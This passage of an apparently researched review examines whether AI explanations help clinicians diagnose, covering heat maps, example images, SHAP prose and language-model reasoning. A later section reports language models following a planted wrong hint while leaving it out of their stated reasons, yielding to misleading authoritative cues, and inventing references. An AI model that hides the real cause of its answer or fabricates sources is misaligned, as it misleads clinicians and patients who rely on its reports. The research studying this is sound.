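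Nicolson and colleagues point out that in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of the AI's explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The intensive care doctors in the study chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for fictional patients. Each doctor treated some patients with AI advice alone and others with AI advice and a list of important features.

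In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations did not increase clinicians' trust in the model. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which is not a significant change. The researchers had expected explanations to increase trust, which would lead clinicians to rely on the model more and so estimate more accurately. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their comfort with the idea of using such a model at work fell from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end.

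### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

The explanations given to sonographers showed similar images but did not name a feature. Heat maps of skin lesions also leave dermatologists to guess which feature of a highlighted region mattered.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to give reasons that dermatologists would recognise. In an experiment with 116 clinicians, the system's reasons agreed closely with those dermatologists gave. The clinicians were also more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, than when they used an AI that gave no reasons. However, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as one in which explanations made no significant difference to diagnostic performance, and greater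 confidence without greater accuracy may not benefit patients.

A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with a standard AI. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles diagnosed correctly. For 100 melanomas and 100 harmless moles, the gain would mean five or six more correct diagnoses.

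The dermatologists' eyes also stopped on more points when they disagreed with the AI or when a lesion was complex. The researchers take this as a sign of mental effort. But it happened with both systems, so it does not show that explanations make dermatologists look more carefully.

This result is some of the best evidence that an explanation in an expert's own terms can improve decisions. But the study compared these explanations with an AI that gave none, and any explanation might have produced the same small gain. To show that the dermatological vocabulary made the difference, researchers would also need a group who saw ordinary heat maps.

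Xu and colleagues compared several displays in an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text from a language model.

Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. With AI, it was right about 21 percentage points more often. The group who saw no explanation gained the most, about 26 points. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that explanations hurt accuracy, but it gives no sign that they helped.

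### Which type of explanation works better

Another experiment compared two types of explanation on chest X-rays. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight cases with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

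| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Overall | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The overall figures follow from the mix of cases:

boxes: 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 ≈ 75.5

typical example: 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 ≈ 70.5

The difference was statistically significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong, though the experiment may have been too small to detect the second difference. If both differences were real, boxes would still lead to more correct diagnoses overall unless the advice was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

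Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes. The researchers measured how readily physicians settled on the AI's diagnosis after only a short look, which they call reliance without verification. Boxes increased this reliance whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians may therefore have been more accurate because they accepted good advice more readily, without checking it any better. They did not rate the usefulness of the two types of advice significantly differently.

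Three radiologists, not software, made all the explanations. Boxes did better than typical examples when the advice was right, but every group received an explanation, so it is possible that neither type was better than the advice alone.

### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians can say they prefer one type of explanation but get better results with another. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 hospital nurses and physicians about a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule, in random order, for each of five artificial patients.

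After each explanation, participants rated how well they understood it and whether it had increased their understanding of the model and their trust in it. They also ranked the five measurements they thought most important, and could revise the ranking. All three types of explanation had positive effects on the ratings and influenced the rankings, with attributions having the clearest effects. Nearly half the participants preferred to see several types together, and they generally liked shorter versions.

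The result fits the German heart specialists' preference for a SHAP chart, but the design may have favoured attributions. For each patient, the attribution display included every measurement shown in the other two explanations. Participants also had to rank measurements by importance, and a feature attribution provides that ranking. A question about what would lower the model's risk estimate might have suited the counterfactuals better.

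Participants' ratings of their own understanding are also weak evidence that they understood. One study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought. An expert had checked that all five patients in Brown and colleagues' study looked high-risk, so the study included no false alarms and cannot show which explanation would help a nurse decide to ignore one.

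Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used feature attributions (mostly heat maps), 11 used example-based explanations, and six used concept-based explanations. They count counterfactual images as examples, and conclude that examples gave the most consistently positive results. Heat maps often raised clinicians' opinion of a system, but rarely improved diagnoses in the better studies.

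The conclusion in favour of examples should be treated with some caution. In the largest study supporting it, 118 participants trusted counterfactual images more than two kinds of heat map and were more satisfied with them, but the review notes that these participants were not experts. Two other favourable studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians. The chest X-ray experiment, with 220 physicians, gives evidence against examples, although a typical film of a disease is a different kind of example from an altered version of the patient's own image.

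There is also little evidence for concept-based explanations. In two studies of prostate scans, with ten radiologists each, feature attributions did not help the radiologists detect lesions, and radiologists in one of the studies complained that the highlighted areas were in the wrong place. In a third study, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately when using interactive concept-based explanations. All three studies involved radiologists reading prostate scans, which makes them easier to compare than most, but they differed in design as well as in the type of explanation.

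### When the advice is wrong

A good explanation should help a clinician reject bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a deliberately biased model. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

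Two of the cases came without AI predictions, to measure each clinician's normal accuracy. Six came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from one with a systematic bias. A random half of the participants, 226 people, also saw explanations based on the patient's images.

Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points above the level without AI when clinicians used the standard model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point rise, like the odds ratio in the brain-scan trial, combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. The biased model's result is more informative because it comes close to Been Kim's test of whether an explanation helps people find out that a system is unsafe. These explanations did not pass that test, at least with hospital clinicians who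 do not specialise in reading images.

Specialists did no better in an experiment covering 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues describe it but left it out of their main analysis because people, not software, had made the explanations. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look at saliency maps any more when the advice was unsafe. This may be why the maps did not help, since physicians who barely look at a map can miss the errors it exposes.

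The only two studies that found a clear benefit for safety used displays that made clinicians compare alternatives. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as Tim Miller recommends. They diagnosed more accurately and judged better when to trust the system than they did with an ordinary prediction. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with no sign of complacency. Both groups were small, but the idea deserves a larger trial.

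Many studies with encouraging results gave participants no wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one of them, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could have lowered participants' performance.

In the brain-scan trial, Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance reduced performance more than over-reliance did. This may be partly because the AI's advice was right on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong on only ten. For example, a clinician who rejected 15% of the right advice and followed 40% of the wrong advice would make six mistakes by rejecting advice and four by following it, even though she would be much more likely to make a mistake when the AI was wrong. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily cause more of the mistakes.

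### Who benefits from an explanation

Radiologists and physicians from other specialties may need different help. Nicolson and colleagues cite the earlier chest X-ray study in which all the advice was correct. Explanations could help physicians from other specialties, but radiologists did not improve significantly. In the brain-scan trial, mainly the less experienced clinicians found annotated advice more useful than plain predictions.

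In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, boxes had an advantage when the advice was right, but for radiologists only if the AI stated low confidence, and for other physicians only if it stated high confidence. One possible reason is that the boxes were tighter at high confidence. A tight box may show a non-specialist where to look, whereas a radiologist may already have found an obvious abnormality and need help only with a doubtful one. This explanation is speculative, and the result was only just significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The stated confidence was also a random number between 65% and 94%, so physicians could not use it to judge whether the advice was right.

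Radiologists seemed better than other physicians at recognising poor advice. Their ratings of how useful the advice was depended more on whether it was correct.

Xu and colleagues tested people with no medical training as well as doctors. In their other experiment, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw its advice:

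| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| The same with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |

Both explanations slightly increased the benefit of correct advice and the harm of incorrect advice. This would happen if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them judge its advice.

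Wrong advice had almost no effect on the accuracy of the primary care physicians in the first experiment. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's report for MIT News, describes clinicians as more likely to recognise the AI's mistakes. This result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw any advice, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on the AI too much, but her accuracy would not have changed.

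The team also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. This is a fairer comparison than one with the public, who had a much easier question. A larger share of the students were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only when the AI was right. But a student who ignored the AI and did not know the diseases could also fit that definition. The same problem affects their finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate at the start, since a physician who recognises few skin diseases will probably be wrong whenever the AI cannot help. To tell deference from lack of knowledge, researchers would need to check how often participants' wrong answers matched the AI's.

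## Explanations written by language models

A large language model seems to solve the vocabulary problem because it can explain a diagnosis in the words a radiologist would use with a colleague. Nobody has to collect example images, draw up a list of concepts or rename the features, and a doctor who wants more detail can ask for it in a chat. The model writes good medical prose because its developers trained it to continue text, much of it by people who were giving reasons, and then to produce answers that score well. This training does not normally compare the reasons the model gives with the computation behind its answer.

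If a language model states its answer before its reasons, those reasons cannot have caused the answer. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer from the text that precedes it. But that text also includes the description of the case, and the model may base its answer on a detail there that its reasons never mention.

Suppose a model writes, "This is a pneumothorax, because a thin line runs parallel to the chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it." The sentence makes claims about the film, about medicine, and about why the model gave this answer. A radiologist can check the first claim by looking at the film and the second from her training. The third could be false even if the first two were true, because the model might have based its answer on a chest drain instead.

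Developers use language models to write explanations in two ways. In the first, the model justifies its own answer. In the second, a conventional model makes the prediction, a method such as SHAP calculates the attributions, and a language model turns those numbers into prose. The prose is easier to check in the second case because readers can compare it with the attributions.

### Testing whether the stated reasons mattered

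*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. Clinicians cannot detect this by grading the text. Someone has to change the model's input and see whether the answer changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One test added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases, but followed it about as often as the others.

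Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user might know the answer, but the explanations that left it out were faulty. The omission is strong evidence that the stated reasons were unfaithful, because the researchers had added the hint that caused the answer. A doctor who saw only the explanation would have read medical arguments for option B.

Hospital records contain hints about the diagnosis, such as a referral letter that mentions "suspected pneumonia". *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that misleading context made models' diagnoses less accurate, especially when the cue seemed to come from an authority. With those cues, the models' stated confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

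Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the passage of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then hid one passage at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time. The share of wrong answers that became right was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong, but each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrong, so this comparison is unreliable.

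Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models, most of them small or openly available, on 150 questions. Each model named about five clinical concepts behind its answer. The team removed each concept from the question in turn and calculated

score = concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all concepts named

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose "low parathyroid hormone", a feature of DiGeorge syndrome. Removing the jaw and palate details from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of its five concepts passed, for a score of 0.60. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233.

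That average isn't the share of stated reasons that were real, because a deletion test can miss a real reason when another finding is enough to support the same answer. In the earlier alert example, resetting the breathing rate alone left the risk unchanged in the same way. This may be why correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 versus 0.398). Textbook cases tend to contain several clues, so a model can still answer correctly when any one of them is removed.

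The test can also pass a stated reason that had no effect on the answer, because models sometimes change their answers even when the facts stay the same. Bolla and colleagues checked for this by rewording the questions without changing the facts. Averaged over the six models, rewording changed the answer about 22.5% of the time, nearly as often as deleting a concept did. For the newborn, one of three rewordings changed the diagnosis. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because rewording a whole question disturbs it more than deleting a phrase, but the changes after deletions may have reflected little more than the models' general instability. In addition, two of the three concepts that passed for the newborn, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function, were conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what the team removed.

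The hint experiment does not have these problems. It shows that a model can leave the decisive cause out of the reasons it gives, but not how often this happens when nobody plants a hint. All these models are older than the best ones now available.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers still help predict what the models will do. Someone who read GPT-4o-mini's explanation that it had relied on the heart defect would have correctly predicted that its answer would change without the defect. Such an explanation can still omit a cause, so its value depends on whether the omitted cause matters for the next patient.

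### Turning attributions into prose

A table of Shapley values shows each feature's measured value, the sign of its contribution and its rank. For the patient from the start of this report, oxygen saturation added 0.35 to the risk and blood pressure added 0.15. A language model might write, "The risk is high mainly because her oxygen saturation is only 84%. Her low blood pressure adds to it, because her organs are not getting enough blood." If her record gives 88%, the value is wrong. The rank would be wrong if the explanation put blood pressure first, and the sign would be wrong if it called her blood pressure reassuring.

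*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates these checks. One language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the finished text gives for each feature. The system then compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. It can't check numbers that the text leaves out, so vague prose can pass more easily than precise prose. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) instead splits the text into single claims and verifies each against a source.

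Neither check covers the last clause, about the patient's organs, unless the source contains it. SHAP shows that low blood pressure raised the output, and the language model added the physiology. A doctor can judge whether the physiology is sound, but it isn't evidence of how the predictive model works, since that model may have learned only that patients with low blood pressure tended to do badly. The prose also makes a correlation sound like a cause, which could encourage the same mistake that was made with the kidney marker in Zurich.

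Prose explanations seem easier to follow than raw Shapley values. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, written accounts scored 0.793 for how well they helped readers understand a prediction, compared with 0.270 for the raw values. The factors they mentioned made up 94% of the total attribution. That figure measures only how much the text covers, and a text could mention every factor but misstate whether one raised or lowered the prediction.

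Errors in the prose may also affect some people more than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education for 400 people from four datasets. The predictive models had not used these people's sex, age or race. The team wrote versions of each prompt that included one of these attributes, left it out or swapped it for another.

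Some values in people's records led the language models to make plausible but false statements. These values were more common in some groups, so those groups got less faithful explanations even when the prompt left out the protected attribute. When the prompt included the attribute, the models explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described their cases more negatively. A more faithful language model removed the first disparity, and withholding the attribute mostly removed the second, but neither step was enough alone.

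Van den Bulck and colleagues write with applicants and students in mind as readers. A social worker or judge could be misled in the same way, since two families with the same Shapley values might get accounts that differ in tone, and she would see only one of them. Checking the text against the table of Shapley values would not reveal the difference in tone. It also would not show whether the values themselves are misleading, in which case even text that reports them accurately would mislead her.

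### Step-by-step reasons for 101 radiologists

The experiment with 101 radiologists, mentioned earlier with Tim Miller's proposal, is the most direct test of whether a language model's reasons improve experts' decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The radiologists, recruited in the United States in late 2025, had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, they read a short description, viewed one or two CT or MRI images, and typed in a diagnosis without a list of options.

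The team assigned them at random to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | Radiologists | How often the advice was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
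| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons also did 7.2 percentage points better than those given only a diagnosis, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The groups were small and the radiologists did not first diagnose the cases unaided, so slightly more skilled radiologists in the group given reasons could account for some of the difference.

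The larger difficulty is that the advice itself was better. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right about 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Suppose radiologists are right in 90% of cases when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. One more case with right advice would then raise their average accuracy by

(0.90 − 0.30) ÷ 20 = 0.03

or three percentage points, even if nobody read the reasons. That would be nearly half of the 7.2.

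Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the step-by-step group's odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times those of the bare-diagnosis group. When they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the reasons, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the list. The team objects that this second analysis drops the cases where the advice made the most difference. It does, but in some of those cases one group simply received a better answer.

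The gain from step-by-step advice over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6 when the team adjusted for how long participants took, how much they wrote and how long the advice was. The gain over a bare diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may overcorrect. Step-by-step advice averaged 189 words and a bare diagnosis 63, so length is part of the difference between them, and the reasons could help by getting people to think for longer. Because everyone in a group read advice of about the same length, it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of format statistically.

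Spitzer and colleagues' figures suggest that step-by-step reasons did not make radiologists much better at rejecting GPT-4's bad advice, although their paper says the reasons worked by helping radiologists recognise its mistakes. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with faulty step-by-step reasons and in 30.6% when it came alone. Faulty reasons also did not seem to put them off a right diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 90.8% when it did not. These comparisons are rough because the groups met different errors.

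The list of five diagnoses did worst on this measure. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. A ranked list evidently works as a recommendation, so this is not a test of Miller's idea, in which the doctor proposes the diagnoses.

The advice came from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024, which current models far surpass. Even so, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. Doctors would gain more from following a better model's advice, but they would also see fewer errors, which might make them less prepared to catch one.

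### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 examined the effect of well-written reasons for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul asked ten readers to interpret 100 chest cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers worked first without help and then with one of two models assigned at random. GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right in 27%.

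Readers given better reasons were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If these ratios apply to a one-point increase on the study's five-point quality scale, a reader who would have accepted 40% of wrong suggestions would accept 53% when the reasons were one point better. A reader who would have rejected 20% of correct suggestions would reject only slightly fewer, about 16%.

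A lump in one patient's chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma and gave reasons that scored four out of five. Four of five readers accepted this diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one, a fungal infection, after reading an excellent rationale for it.

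Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, and readers who were confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the earlier finding that radiologists were better than other physicians at judging poor advice. However, Song and colleagues did not randomly assign good and poor reasons to the same wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for and easier to believe, so the odds ratio may overstate the effect of the quality of the writing.

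GPT-5 received descriptions, so the facts in its written reasons may come from whoever wrote those descriptions. If a radiologist has already recorded a ring-shaped shadow, a model that mentions the ring is repeating her observation. In a study of 12 readers and 40 brain scans, also reported by AuntMinnie, the models worked from each reader's own description, and their accuracy was closely related to its quality. A reader who describes a scan wrongly may get fluent reasons for the wrong diagnosis and mistake them for a second opinion on the image.

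Asking doctors whether they are satisfied will not reveal such problems. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians at an Israeli hospital submitted 50 real treatment dilemmas. They questioned GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence (a tool built for medicine) directly about half of the dilemmas. For the other half, they rated answers from the same three models and a human researcher without knowing who or what had written each answer. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both stages.

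The team then looked up the references in the answers and found that 65% of those from o1 did not exist, while all of those from OpenEvidence did. Yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across the models, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to reference quality.

MedINT, a company that sells clinical AI and collaborated on the study, goes further in a press release, saying that satisfaction did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness. The paper did not measure either. An answer with invented references may still recommend the right treatment, and five physicians are too few to show how doctors in general respond. But invented references are among the easiest faults to find, and the physicians' ratings did not reflect them.

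### What an expert can check in a written reason

One case in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues was a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years. She had a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver, and surgeons had removed the eye to relieve her pain and obtain tissue. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed an eye melanoma that had spread, and gave six reasons.

A radiologist can compare those reasons with the record, which includes the blindness, the mass and the liver findings. One reason has the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the record contains no pathology result, only a mention that surgeons took tissue. A careful reader would catch this factual error. The radiologist can also judge the medical logic, such as whether such a melanoma would be likely to spread to the liver.

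A doctor reading GPT-4's explanation cannot tell whether the model used the scans. The written description already included every imaging finding GPT-4 cited, so it could have produced the same six reasons without the images. Testing this would require running the case again without the images, or with another patient's. A doctor can try a simple version by deleting a finding from the description and asking again. She should first ask the unchanged question several times, because if the answer varies anyway, a change after the deletion is only weak evidence that the finding affected it.
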